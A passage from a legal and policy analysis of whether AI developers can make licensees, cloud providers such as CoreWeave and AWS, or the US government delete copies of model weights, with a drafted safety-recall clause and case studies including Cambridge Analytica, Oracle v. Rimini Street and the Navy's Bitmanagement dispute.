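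Under Meta's licences, a user whose licence has ended must "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". Google's terms are more thorough, requiring the user to delete "all copies of Gemma and Model Derivatives in your possession or control". "Control" matters because many companies run models on rented machines. A company that stored Gemma on a cloud provider's disks could order the files erased, so it would have to do so. Neither clause sets a deadline or mentions backups, although Google's "all copies" ought to include them.

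The CoreWeave agreements make CoreWeave, which owns the machines, responsible for deleting customer data. They define that data to include any files the customer uploads, creates or stores on the machines, which would cover weights. CoreWeave promised OpenAI a "zero retention policy", in line with security standards set out partly in an exhibit that it did not publish with the agreement. It also promised to remove OpenAI's technology and confidential information from servers before selling or transferring them, but this promise is among the terms that apply if CoreWeave ends the contract. If OpenAI ended it, OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the zero retention policy.

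CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta has a fuller procedure:

1. While the contract runs, Meta can delete its own files.
2. When the contract expires or Meta closes its account, Meta may ask CoreWeave to delete all its data, "including existing copies".
3. CoreWeave may wait for a recovery period, whose length it blacked out.
4. CoreWeave then deletes the data as soon as reasonably practicable, unless the law requires it to keep the data longer.

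The recovery period helps a customer that forgot to save something before leaving, but it also keeps a model that the developer wants to eliminate on someone else's disks during that time. Another clause requires CoreWeave to delete data securely once it no longer needs the data for the service, but that clause refers back to the request procedure. Meta would be wise to send the request rather than assume that deletion is automatic.

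Both CoreWeave agreements make an exception when the law requires a company to keep copies. The usual reason is a legal hold, a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit or an investigation. A company under a legal hold could keep a model without breaking the contract, even after the developer had asked for its deletion.

Confidentiality agreements often also let the holder keep backup copies until its systems routinely overwrite them, provided the holder keeps them secret. This is reasonable for old emails, which are tedious to pick out of an archive and do little harm there, but it is a poor rule for weights because anyone who restored the backup would have the complete model.

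### Certificates and inspections

A developer usually cannot inspect a holder's disks, so a contract may require a certificate of destruction. The certificate is most useful if it names every version of the model, lists the systems the holder searched, and gives the date and method of erasure. It should also disclose any copy the holder kept because of a legal hold. A senior officer who has to sign the certificate has a reason to make sure the search was thorough.

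Even an honest officer can certify only what the company knows. Mistral's early customer could have signed a certificate in good faith without knowing that an employee had taken a copy of the model home. A certificate is most reliable when the holder restricts access to the files and records who copies them.

The termination clauses in Meta's and Google's licences don't require a certificate of deletion, which the companies could hardly collect from everyone who had downloaded a model. The published text of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI doesn't require one either, though the unpublished security exhibit may.

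OpenAI can ask for information about CoreWeave's security standards, and the agreement refers to OpenAI's right to test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, provided OpenAI shares the results. These rights would help OpenAI judge whether an outsider could steal its files, but they don't allow it to send an auditor to search for leftover copies.

The threat of damages gives CoreWeave another reason to comply. The agreement limits how much each company can owe the other, but the limit does not apply to breaches of confidentiality. If CoreWeave used OpenAI's weights itself or gave them to someone else, its liability could be unlimited. If it failed to wipe an old disk, it might argue that it had broken only the security standards, for which the agreement does set a limit, though the amount is redacted. Damages would also do little to help OpenAI if the weights had already leaked.

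### Fine-tuned versions

Suppose a bank licenses a model and trains it further on the bank's own documents. The new weights are mostly a slightly altered version of the developer's work, but they also contain information that belongs to the bank. The developer would want the new weights destroyed along with the originals because they probably have the same dangerous abilities. The bank would want to keep them because it paid to make them.

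Google's terms extend the duty to delete to "Model Derivatives", which include fine-tuned versions. Meta's termination clause names only the "Llama Materials". A user could argue that its fine-tuned version is not part of those materials, and Meta could answer that nobody can run that version without using Llama. Meta probably has the better argument, but naming derivatives in the clause would have avoided the dispute.

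NVIDIA supplies models to businesses as well as making chips. Its licence for companies evaluating its software and models gives NVIDIA a permanent, irrevocable right to use and sell any derivative models they make, including models created by transferring patterns from the weights. The companies don't have to hand over the files, so NVIDIA could have the right to use a customer's fine-tuned model without ever receiving a copy.

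A developer can also limit what leaves its machines. Under Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use*, the company may let customers download certain open models along with their changes to them, but not the weights of its own models unless it agrees in writing. If a customer modifies one of the company's own models and the result stays on machines that Thinking Machines controls, the company can delete it without the customer's help.

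Requirements to return or destroy copies are harder to apply to models trained on another model's answers, because these need not contain any of its weights. Bioptimus, a French company that makes AI models for biology, forbids buyers in its contract from using its product, including outputs and weights, to train or improve certain other AI models. If a buyer broke that rule, the new model might still be useful to them long after the original was returned or destroyed.

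### Which duties outlive the contract

A survival clause lists the terms that continue after the contract ends. Confidentiality is normally among them, because otherwise a partner could publish the weights the day after termination. The survival clause in CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI lists confidentiality, OpenAI's ownership of its data, and the zero retention policy.

Google's list of sections that survive termination includes the one containing the duty to delete. Meta's omits it, listing only the sections on warranties, liability and governing law. The omission probably makes no practical difference, because a duty that begins at termination would be meaningless if it also ended then, and a court would be unlikely to read the licence that way. Still, a developer drafting a licence for a more valuable model should list the duty.

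The four agreements differ most in who has to act and when:

| Agreement | Who must delete | When | What they must delete | Exceptions in the deletion terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama licences | The user | When the licence ends | The "Llama Materials" | None |
| Google's Gemma terms | The user | When the licence ends | All copies and derived models that the user has or controls | None |
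| CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI | CoreWeave | Under its zero retention policy, and before it sells or transfers servers after ending the contract | Files that OpenAI stored or created on the servers | Legal duties |
| CoreWeave's agreement with Meta | CoreWeave, at Meta's request | After the contract expires or Meta closes its account | All Meta's stored data, including existing copies | Recovery period and legal duties |

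### When the developer changes its mind about safety

The Llama and Gemma licences set strict rules for what a user must do after termination, but termination depends on the user's misconduct. If Google discovered that a Gemma model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it could not use the termination clause to end the licence of a company that had followed every term. The company could lawfully keep and continue using the model.

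Waiting for a licence to expire is no better, because the companies chose the date before anyone knew about the danger. A right to terminate on notice is more useful, since the developer can use it without a breach. But it usually ends the whole agreement, so a developer that used it against a cloud provider that resells its models might have to stop selling all of them there to remove one. The notice period would also have to pass first, and ninety days, though reasonable for moving a business to new machines, is a very long time to leave a dangerous model running.

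This gap matters when a partner runs the copies, as AWS does in Bedrock and Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. It hardly matters when a developer rents machines and runs the model itself, as OpenAI does on CoreWeave's "bare metal" (whole physical servers). OpenAI needs CoreWeave's promises only for whatever might be left on the hardware.

An early version of Google's Gemma terms came closer to a right of recall, because it required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma" (Willison, 2024). If Google had discovered a dangerous flaw, it could have released a corrected version and told users they had to try to switch. Willison then found that similar wording was not uncommon in other licences.

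That duty was much weaker than a recall. Users only had to make reasonable efforts, and they could use a new version without deleting the old one. The clause also would not have helped Google withdraw a model without replacing it. Willison still disliked it, because people often run their own copy of a model to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. A business that had built a product on the model would object even more to losing it altogether.

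Neither Meta's nor Google's termination clause lets the company recall a model over new safety concerns. The readable parts of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI contain no such right, but OpenAI can delete the model itself. These few documents are weak evidence about the private contracts. Anthropic's lawyers could easily have asked AWS for a right to recall models over safety concerns, and AWS might have agreed, since it would not want to sell a model that its developer considered dangerous. But a developer that relied on terms like the published ones would have no right to demand a recall.

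### A clause that would allow a safety recall

A developer could close the gap with a clause along these lines:

1. The Developer may recall a Model by written notice if its board decides in good faith that copies held by others create a serious risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The Partner need not have breached this Agreement.
2. The Developer must at the same time stop offering the Model itself and recall it from all its other partners.
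3. The Partner must stop running the Model within 24 hours of the notice.
4. Within 14 days of the notice, the Partner must erase every copy of the weights in its possession or control, including backups, converted and fine-tuned versions, and subcontractors' copies. It must also destroy the decryption keys.
5. If the law requires the Partner to keep a copy, it must keep only one, encrypted and offline. It must give the key to an independent custodian and erase the copy when the legal duty ends.
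6. Within 21 days of the notice, an officer of the Partner must certify the erasure and list the systems searched. For one year, an independent auditor may inspect those systems.
7. The Developer must refund any fees paid in advance for the Model and compensate the Partner for its fine-tuned versions and the cost of switching, up to an agreed limit.
8. The Partner may ask an agreed expert to review the recall. The review may delay erasure by up to 30 days, but the Partner may not run the Model during that time.
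9. These terms last for as long as the Partner has a copy. The Partner may not transfer a copy to anyone who has not accepted them.

The first term fills the gap by letting the developer require deletion whenever it judges a model dangerous. A partner would object that the developer could abuse this power. Microsoft, for example, competes with OpenAI for business customers, and might suspect that OpenAI had declared a popular model dangerous just to move those customers to its own service. Microsoft would probably want a government agency or outside evaluator to confirm the danger first. OpenAI could reasonably reply that this would take too long, and that explaining the danger to more people might make it worse.

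The second term is a less burdensome protection against abuse. A developer that had to give up its own sales of the model, and upset all its other partners, would be unlikely to issue a recall for commercial advantage. The developer could still keep an archived copy, which Anthropic would need to do to honour its promise to preserve old weights. Some partners would find that unfair, but if the recall was a mistake, the developer could deliver the model again from the archive.

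The 24-hour limit would cause the most trouble for a cloud company that resells the model. AWS has business customers who use Claude in their own products and expect months of warning before a model is withdrawn. Its contracts with them would have to let it withdraw a model at a day's notice, and some banks and hospitals might refuse to sign. AWS would push for a longer period, or for permission to keep the model running for a few essential customers under supervision. A developer should resist a general extension, because stopping the model reduces the danger faster than any other step and is easy to undo.

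Erasure is less urgent once the model has stopped running, so the fourth term allows two weeks for it. The partner needs that time to search its regions and backups. It would object most strongly to losing the fine-tuned versions, which the developer could not replace from its archive. The clause lets the partner keep its training data, so it could make new ones later. The clause does not cover models trained only on the recalled model's answers. Covering them would be safer, but a large partner might have hundreds of such models and no reliable record of which answers went into each. A developer especially worried about these models could ask for a right to test them.

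The fifth term deals with legal holds. An encrypted copy whose key is held by a custodian would satisfy most demands to preserve evidence. Neither the partner nor a thief could run that copy without the custodian's help. Partners would probably accept this, but their lawyers would want to confirm that each court or regulator did too.

A cloud company would be much less willing to admit an auditor, because its storage systems also contain other customers' data. The sixth term therefore calls for an independent auditor rather than the developer's own staff. The partner might also insist that the auditor examine only storage records and deletion logs, so the developer would be relying on records the partner had produced.

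Compensation would be hard to negotiate. A partner would want its lost profits as well as its costs, and for a best-selling model those profits could be enormous. A developer that had to pay them might hesitate to recall a dangerous model, so the clause covers only direct costs, up to a limit. In return, a partner that thinks a recall is unjustified can contest it through the expert review before losing its files, though the model stays switched off while the expert decides.

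The last term keeps the clause in force after the rest of the contract ends, and after the partner sells the part of its business that has the model. Without it, a partner could keep an old copy until the agreement expired, and the developer would no longer have the right to recall it.

A developer has the most bargaining power before it delivers a model, when the partner wants the weights but does not yet have them. After that, the developer needs the partner's agreement to add a clause on returning or destroying copies. Microsoft has no obvious reason to accept one for the OpenAI models it already has the right to use, unless OpenAI offers something valuable in exchange. But the two companies rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again six months later, so OpenAI may well get another chance to ask.

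## Could a court make a company delete its copy?

A developer can sue a partner that refuses to delete a model. Under US law, the developer would have to prove that the partner broke a contract or violated another of the developer's legal rights. It would then have to persuade the judge to issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something) instead of awarding money.

The danger the model poses matters mostly when the judge chooses the remedy. It does not by itself give the developer a claim against a partner that has kept to its licence.

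### Which rights could the developer rely on?

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. If a licence has ended and contains a return-or-destroy clause, the developer has to prove little more than that the partner still has the files. However, Henderson and Lemley (2024) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that federal copyright law overrides state laws that duplicate it, and contract law is state law. Courts in some parts of the US therefore won't enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect, and copyright may well not protect weights.

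Henderson and Lemley wrote about the standard terms that AI companies attach to their models and outputs, and the risk is probably smaller for a negotiated licence. A partner that promises to keep files secret and erase them on a certain date has accepted duties that copyright law does not impose, so a court has less reason to treat the contract as a substitute for copyright.

The developer could also use the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which avoids this problem because it is a federal law. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), in a US chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, describes a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit that description well. A developer can share them with a partner under a duty of confidentiality without losing protection.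 Published weights aren't secret, so Meta could not use this law to recover Llama.

The Act forbids acquiring a trade secret by improper means, and disclosing or using it without permission. A partner that runs a model after its licence has ended is plainly using the secret, but a partner that only keeps the files on a disk may not be. The developer would then have to argue that the partner threatens to use or disclose the secret. Section 1836 of title 18 of the U.S. Code lets a court act against threatened as well as actual misappropriation, and require "affirmative actions" to protect the secret, which could include deletion. In exceptional circumstances, the judge may instead let the partner keep using the secret in return for a royalty.

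The same section of the U.S. Code allows a judge to order a seizure without warning the other side, "but only in extraordinary circumstances". Federal officers could carry a server out of a customer's office, but they could hardly seize a model that a cloud company has loaded onto shared machines in a dozen regions.

Copyright would help the developer, because courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, but it may not cover weights at all. Henderson and Lemley think it usually doesn't, for two reasons. First, copyright requires a human author, and the training process sets the individual weights. The developer's staff choose the data and the method, which Henderson and Lemley liken to instructing a commissioned artist. Second, copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

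Compiled software is also functional and unreadable, yet copying all of it infringes copyright. A developer could argue that the same rule should apply to a partner's complete copy of the weights. But people write the source code that software is compiled from, so the comparison doesn't resolve the problem that the weights lack a human author.

Chambers also considers copyright in weights unlikely and reports that no US decision had squarely established it by mid-2026. Patents don't cover bare numbers. A developer might add a copyright claim to its lawsuit but would be unwise to depend on it.

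Even if a court recognised the copyright, a partner could break the licence without infringing the copyright. Courts distinguish the conditions that limit a licensee's permission to copy from the licensee's other promises. A partner that made extra copies for an unauthorised subcontractor might infringe the copyright, but one that skipped a security audit would probably only have broken the contract.

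### Why a judge might order payment instead

The US Supreme Court set out the test for a permanent injunction in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes in full. MercExchange had a patent on a kind of electronic marketplace, and a jury had found that eBay infringed it. To make eBay stop, MercExchange had to show that:

1. it had suffered an irreparable injury;
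2. money and other ordinary legal remedies could not adequately compensate it;
3. the balance of hardships between the two companies justified an injunction;
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The Supreme Court noted that it treats copyright the same way. Chambers gives the same framework for AI disputes and adds that courts don't presume irreparable harm. Judges ask similar questions before ordering a company to perform a contract.

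The developer of a closed model has a good argument that its injury is irreparable, because no payment can make the weights secret again if the partner's copy leaks. The partner would reply that the developer already put a price on sharing the model by licensing it for a fee. The trial judge in the eBay case reasoned similarly, but the Supreme Court held that willingness to license doesn't always rule out an injunction. A judge might still count that willingness somewhat against the developer, particularly if it had licensed the same model to many companies.

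The hardship to the partner would depend on how much it used the model. If thousands of businesses relied on AWS's copy, the disruption to them would count against an injunction. Evidence that the model was dangerous would count in favour of one, as long as the developer acted consistently with that evidence. For example, if OpenAI were still selling a model, a judge would be unlikely to believe that it was too dangerous for Microsoft to keep.

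In eBay, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote an opinion, joined by three other justices, warning that companies can use the threat of an injunction as a "bargaining tool" to charge exorbitant fees. He was writing about firms that own patents only to license them. A partner could make a similar accusation against a developer that demanded deletion during talks about a new contract.

Suing can also delay deletion, because the lawsuit would put the partner under a legal hold, which according to Chambers covers checkpoints (saved versions of a model). A judge also cannot restore a deleted model if the partner later wins and nobody else has a copy. Before trial, a judge would therefore be more likely to make the partner stop running the model and lock the files away than to order deletion.

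Such a preliminary injunction can come quickly. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026, and Judge Lin blocked the supply chain designation that month. A quick order to stop using the model would remove much of the danger, but someone could still steal the files until the court allowed the partner to erase them.

### One licence, five cases

Suppose a partner has a copy of a model under a licence that runs through 2032, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's released models. In 2027 the developer decides the model is too dangerous to exist. The contract requires the partner to delete its copies when the licence ends, but does not let the developer recall a model over safety concerns.

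| Case | Situation | Would a US court order deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The partner complies with the licence | Almost certainly not while the licence runs |
| (b) | The partner has breached the licence | Possibly, if the breach lets the developer end the licence |
| (c) | The licence has expired | Probably |
| (d) | The partner says it has deleted the model but has not | Very probably, if the developer can prove it |
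| (e) | The developer is bankrupt and the partner relies on section 365(n) | Almost certainly not while the licence runs |

In case (a) the developer has no legal claim, so the judge would not reach the eBay test. The developer could argue that the partner owes it a duty of good faith, or that the danger has defeated the purpose of the contract. Judges rarely let such arguments override express terms, especially when both sides are large companies whose lawyers could have written a recall clause. The developer could still offer to buy back the licence, or ask a public authority to act.

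The outcome in case (b) depends on the breach. Suppose the partner let a subcontractor store the weights without permission. If the subcontractor erased its copy within the time the contract allowed for fixing a breach, the licence would continue and the developer would be no better off than in case (a).

If the weights had already leaked from the subcontractor, the partner could not fix the breach. The developer could then end the licence, which would require the partner to delete its copy. The partner might deny that the breach was serious enough to justify termination, and it could keep running the model during the lawsuit unless the developer won a preliminary injunction. It would also point out that the developer had wanted the model deleted for an unrelated reason. That would not invalidate a proper termination, but the judge might examine the alleged breach more sceptically.

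Case (c) is set in January 2033, when the licence has run out and the partner still has the files. The developer now has a strong contract claim, because the partner promised to delete them and no longer has any right to use the model. But a model more than five years old may have little commercial value, and better ones may be free to download, so the developer would struggle to show irreparable injury unless the model was still unusually dangerous. Deleting an old model would also do the partner little harm, though, which makes an injunction easier to justify.

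The developer's position in 2033 would be much weaker if the contract did not require the partner to delete anything. The developer could probably stop the partner from running the model. But to have the files erased, it would have to convince a judge that the partner was likely to use or disclose the model, even though the partner had apparently stopped using it.

For case (d), suppose the partner gave up its licence for a refund in 2027, sent the developer a certificate of destruction, and secretly kept a copy. It would have broken its agreement and might have committed fraud. Few judges would let a company keep files it had lied about destroying, and a judge might also appoint an outside expert to check the deletion.

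The developer would first have to find out about the secret copy and get enough evidence to start a lawsuit, perhaps from a former employee. It could then use discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is broad in the US, and Chambers notes that it can extend to the weights themselves. The developer could also ask for storage records and internal emails.

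In case (e) the developer has gone bankrupt. A bankrupt company, or the trustee who takes over its affairs, can reject contracts that both sides are still performing. In 1985 an appeals court let a bankrupt company use this power to take away another firm's licence for a metal-coating process. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, which protects businesses holding intellectual property licences when the company that granted them goes bankrupt.

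If the developer went bankrupt and rejected the licence, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code would let the partner keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy for the rest of the licence term. The partner would have to continue paying royalties, and it couldn't make the developer provide updates or new models. The Code counts trade secrets as intellectual property, so the partner would not have to prove that copyright covers the weights.

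A recall clause would probably still work after a bankruptcy, since the partner keeps its old rights along with their limits. But a trustee might not want to use it, because the trustee's job is to raise money for the developer's creditors and the licence brings in royalties until 2032. The trustee might also sell the developer's own copy of the weights to the highest bidder, in which case both the partner and a new owner would have copies.

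### The Cambridge Analytica certificates

Facebook faced something like case (d) with personal data. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, collected information on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. In 2014 and 2015 he broke Facebook's rules by passing data on about 30 million Americans to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

Facebook told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data in December 2015, after *The Guardian* reported the transfer, according to an SEC complaint (2019). Cambridge Analytica replied that it had done so. At that point, Kogan and the company had told Facebook only about personality scores Kogan had calculated.

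In June 2016 Kogan signed a certificate as part of a settlement with Facebook. He now reported that he had also transferred users' names, birthdays, locations and some of their "likes", which contradicted the earlier account, so Facebook knew that the first assurances had been wrong. Facebook did not receive a certificate from Cambridge Analytica until April 2017, almost sixteen months after its original demand. In that certificate Alexander Nix, a director of the firm's parent company, stated that all the data had been "accounted for and permanently deleted", including from backup storage.

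The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, searched the company's premises under a warrant in March 2018. *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (ICO, 2018) reported that investigators had seized servers no longer connected to the company's systems. They also had evidence that other organisations had copies of all or part of the data. The ICO wrote that this potentially called the certificates into question.

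According to the regulator's final letter to Parliament (ICO 2020), the company's staff searched the servers by keyword for Kogan's data in early 2016. Around the time Nix signed the certificate, they ran scripts on linked databases, backup files and storage at AWS, which removed a good deal of data that the search had missed. Staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked. The ICO also found data in people's Gmail accounts, and evidence that it had reached two universities and another company.

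None of this proves that Nix knowingly signed a false certificate, because a badly organised company that tried to delete everything could have left the same traces. Either way, Facebook could not check the signed statement, which came from a company that had already given it a wrong answer.

The assurances were also worded too narrowly. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica 'Retained Facebook Data Derivatives'* describes a report in *The Observer* that Facebook had demanded the deletion of everything derived from its data. In January 2016 Cambridge Analytica confirmed only that it had deleted "the data we received from Dr Kogan", which did not cover the predictive models it had built from that data. Similarly, a partner could truthfully certify that it had deleted the weights it received from a developer while keeping its own fine-tuned versions.

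Facebook also kept telling investors that misuse of its users' data was only a possibility, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's charges. A developer with public shareholders would have a similar reason not to rely on a doubtful certificate of deletion when announcing that a dangerous model was gone.

Weights should be easier to find than Kogan's data, which Cambridge Analytica had merged into larger databases. An exact copy of a model consists of a few very large files whose contents the developer knows. Even so, the ICO's experience is discouraging. Its investigators had search warrants and examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, but at the end the ICO still required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted what they held.

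### Oracle's long fight with Rimini Street

Oracle took its dispute to court. It sells software that large organisations use for tasks such as payroll, and it charges them for updates and support. Rimini Street, its largest competitor in support, kept copies of Oracle's software on its own machines to develop updates for its clients. The federal appeals court for the western US recounts what followed in the Ninth Circuit's *Oracle USA, Inc. v. Rimini Street, Inc* (2023):

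| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Oracle sues Rimini for copyright infringement |
| 2014 | The judge decides some of the claims in Oracle's favour |
| 2015 | A jury finds for Oracle on the remaining copyright claims and awards $35.6 million |
| 2018 | The appeals court sends the first injunction back, and the judge issues a new one |
| 2019 | The appeals court upholds most of the new injunction; Oracle asks to investigate whether Rimini is obeying it |
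| 2022 | The judge holds Rimini in contempt on five of ten suspected violations |
| 2023 | The appeals court upholds four of the contempt findings and reverses the fifth |

Oracle already had an injunction against Rimini, but it still needed 18 months of discovery and a seven-day trial to prove that Rimini was in contempt of court, which means disobeying a judge's order. The judge set the penalty at $630,000 ($100,000 for each of six wilful violations and $30,000 for one that was not wilful) and made Rimini pay Oracle's legal fees. The appeals court reversed the fifth finding and told him to recalculate the penalty.

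One of the findings that survived concerned Oracle files that Rimini should not have had on its systems. Clients had emailed them to Rimini's staff, twice without being asked. Company policy required employees to quarantine the files immediately, but they did not, and in two of the three incidents they forwarded the files to colleagues and saved them on shared drives. An engineer could just as carelessly copy a two-terabyte model to a shared drive, though nobody is likely to email one.

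In the Ninth Circuit, a company that violates a court order can avoid contempt penalties if it followed a reasonable interpretation of the order in good faith, if it substantially complied, or if its violation was only technical. A partner that erased 40 copies of a model and overlooked one backup might claim substantial compliance. A judge who understood that the backup contained the whole model ought to reject that defence, so the developer would want the injunction to state that a single remaining copy is a violation.

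A second case between the two companies led to a deletion order. Rimini had changed its methods and sued in October 2014 for a ruling that the new ones were lawful. The trial court decided that they still infringed Oracle's copyrights and ordered Rimini to delete various software files, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Oracle International Corporation v. Rimini Street, Inc* (2024). That judgment was on appeal by August 2023, almost nine years after the suit began. In December 2024 the appeals court cancelled the parts of the injunction that Rimini had challenged and sent the case back. It is unclear from Stanford's summary whether those parts included the deletion order.

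Oracle also started from a stronger legal position than an AI developer would, because people wrote its software and copyright clearly covers it. A developer's claim under one clear deletion clause should go faster than Oracle's dispute, which involved four products and thousands of clients. But Oracle needed twelve years to get its first contempt finding, and even a lawsuit that took a quarter as long would last three years. By then, most frontier models have been replaced by better ones. The developer would want a preliminary injunction within weeks, because the final judgment might come too late to protect the model's commercial value and far too late to prevent a disaster.

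### Why a developer might not sue

Henderson and Lemley report that, as of December 2024, no developer had asked a court for an injunction or money to enforce its terms of use. They suspect that developers doubt a court would uphold the terms. A developer with a negotiated licence has less reason for that doubt, but the developer may depend on the company it would be suing.

Oracle could sue Rimini freely because Rimini was a rival and Oracle needed nothing from it. Anthropic, by contrast, depends on AWS for sales and computing power. If Anthropic sued AWS over a copy of Claude, AWS would have to honour its existing contracts, but it could give Anthropic low priority the next time it had spare chips to rent, or steer its customers towards other developers' models.

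A lawsuit would also draw attention to the model. To argue that the public interest required deletion, Anthropic would have to explain the danger to a judge. Courts can keep documents under seal, but thieves who heard about the case would learn who had a copy and would have reason to think the model was worth stealing.

Anthropic could instead use the next Claude model as leverage. If its contract lets it decide whether to deliver that model to AWS, it could make deleting an old model a condition of delivery, and AWS would probably comply within weeks.

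The same tactic would be riskier for OpenAI, because Microsoft's licence already covers models that OpenAI has yet to make. If OpenAI withheld one to force a deletion, Microsoft might sue. Microsoft also develops its own models, and it needs OpenAI's less as they improve.

A developer has less to lose by suing a small customer. If a bank refused to delete Mistral's weights, Mistral could sue without risking much of its business, though it might never learn that the bank still had them. A developer is most likely to sue one of its largest partners after their relationship has broken down, when it no longer depends on the partner and the partner no longer expects a new model.

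## Could a developer make a government delete its copy?

Unlike a company, a government has sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue it unless it has consented, usually by passing a law. The US Congress has consented to many kinds of lawsuit, but each law limits which court may hear the case and what the court may order. In a dispute over copied software, the court can usually order the government only to pay compensation, not to delete its copy.

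The government's immunity from lawsuits matters most for copies on its own disks. If Palantir or AWS has the copy, the developer can still sue that company under their contract, although the company may argue that the government told it to keep the files.

### What the developer could claim

| Claim against the US government | What the developer could win |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Money, and perhaps a declaration of its rights |
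| Copyright infringement | Money |
| Misuse of a trade secret | Nothing, if the government's conduct is otherwise lawful |
| Taking of private property | Money |
| Unlawful action by officials | An order to stop or undo the action |

If an agency ignored a return-or-destroy clause, the developer would first need a ruling from the official in charge of the contract. It could then take its claim to the Court of Federal Claims or a board of contract appeals, which can award compensation but do not normally order an agency to do what it promised. The developer usually can't sue in an ordinary federal court instead, because judges there dismiss cases that are essentially contract claims.

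The developer might still get a ruling on who is right. The U.S. Code (2011) lets the Court of Federal Claims hear contractors' disputes about "rights in tangible or intangible property" and "other nonmonetary disputes". A judge could therefore declare that a licence had ended and that the agency had no right to the files. Agencies usually respect such rulings, but a declaration does not set a deadline for deleting the files.

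Only a company with a direct government contract can normally bring these claims. Claude first reached the military through Palantir, so Palantir would have to bring the claim for those copies. Anthropic's own July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a kind of deal that falls outside most procurement law. It is less settled which court would hear a dispute over such a deal.

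Copyright law would help a developer even less, because 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b) makes a suit for "reasonable and entire compensation as damages" the "exclusive action" for infringement by the U.S. government. A judge therefore can't order an agency to destroy infringing copies, as a judge could order a company to do. The same limit protects contractors who infringe with the government's consent. The section, including the government's consent to be sued, doesn't apply to claims that arise in a foreign country, so a developer might have no copyright claim at all over a copy on an American base in Germany.

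The Defend Trade Secrets Act is a developer's best legal tool against many private partners, but it exempts any "otherwise lawful activity" by a federal or state body. The developer could argue that keeping files in breach of a contract is unlawful. A judge might well reply that the breach is a matter for the Court of Federal Claims.

A different law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and this gives the developer its best basis for an injunction. In *Megapulse v. Lewis* (1982), a federal appeals court let a manufacturer sue in an ordinary court to stop the Coast Guard from releasing the company's technical data, because the claim rested on that law and on property rights. A developer could use the same argument if an agency planned to give its weights to a competitor. But the disclosure law would not apply to an agency that kept the weights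 secret on its own network.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The owner normally cannot block the taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that won such a claim would be paid, but the government would keep its copy of the model.

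### The Navy's 429,604 copies

Bitmanagement, a small German company, made BS Contact Geo, a program for displaying three-dimensional graphics. The US Navy used it alongside its own software to show staff virtual models of bases. By 2012 the Navy had paid for 119 copies, according to Crowell & Moring's *Stopped in its Tracks* (2021).

The Navy then wanted to make BS Contact Geo available much more widely. Bitmanagement went along with this on the understanding that Flexera, a licence-management program, would limit the number of simultaneous users. In July 2013 the Navy began installing BS Contact Geo on all the unclassified Windows computers on its main US network, and it later admitted to installing 429,604 copies there.

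Flexera did not work as planned. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2022), the Court of Federal Claims found that Flexera never monitored the version that ran inside web browsers, and that the Navy disabled it for the desktop version in 2015.

Bitmanagement sued in July 2016. The trial judge ruled for the Navy, finding that the company's dealings with the Navy had given it an implied licence to make the copies. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court above the Court of Federal Claims, agreed that there was an implied licence but held that it depended on the Navy using Flexera. The court therefore found that the Navy had infringed the copyright, and sent the case back to the trial judge to decide the damages.

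Bitmanagement first asked for $155.4 million, or $259 for each of 600,000 copies. On appeal it asked for $85.9 million, or $200 for each of 429,567. The judge instead worked out what the two sides would have agreed in 2013 if they had negotiated a licence, and priced it mainly by use:

- 597 individual users × $200 = $119,400
- 100 licences for simultaneous users × $350 = $35,000
- Total = $154,400

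The Federal Circuit upheld this sum in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025). The award was less than 0.2% of what the company sought on appeal and came to about 36 cents a copy. The Navy also owed money for the delay in paying.

No court made the Navy delete anything. In September 2016, two months after Bitmanagement sued, the Navy uninstalled the program from all its computers and then reinstalled it on 34 of them "for inventory purposes". Both sides agreed that the Navy kept using the program until November 2017.

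### From graphics software to weights

Bitmanagement had a copyright to enforce, but a developer may not, because copyright might not cover model weights. If it doesn't, the developer can't recover under section 1498(b) and would have to seek compensation for breach of contract or a taking of its property.

Even if copyright did cover weights, the way the courts calculated damages would be a problem. The Navy paid almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of copies that nobody opened. An agency that kept a model on a backup drive and never ran it might also owe very little, even though a thief could run that backup as well as any other copy. Damages also compensate only for the owner's loss, so a danger to the public would not increase them.

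A frontier developer would have some advantages that Bitmanagement lacked. Bitmanagement's revenue was falling by about half each year, and the judge concluded that the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position. Anthropic or OpenAI could demand far more for a licence. Each would also have a written agreement, and Crowell & Moring's *Thank You for Trusting Us* reports that such an agreement is enough to rule out an implied licence on the same subject. An agency therefore could not easily claim that the developer had silently agreed to extra copies.

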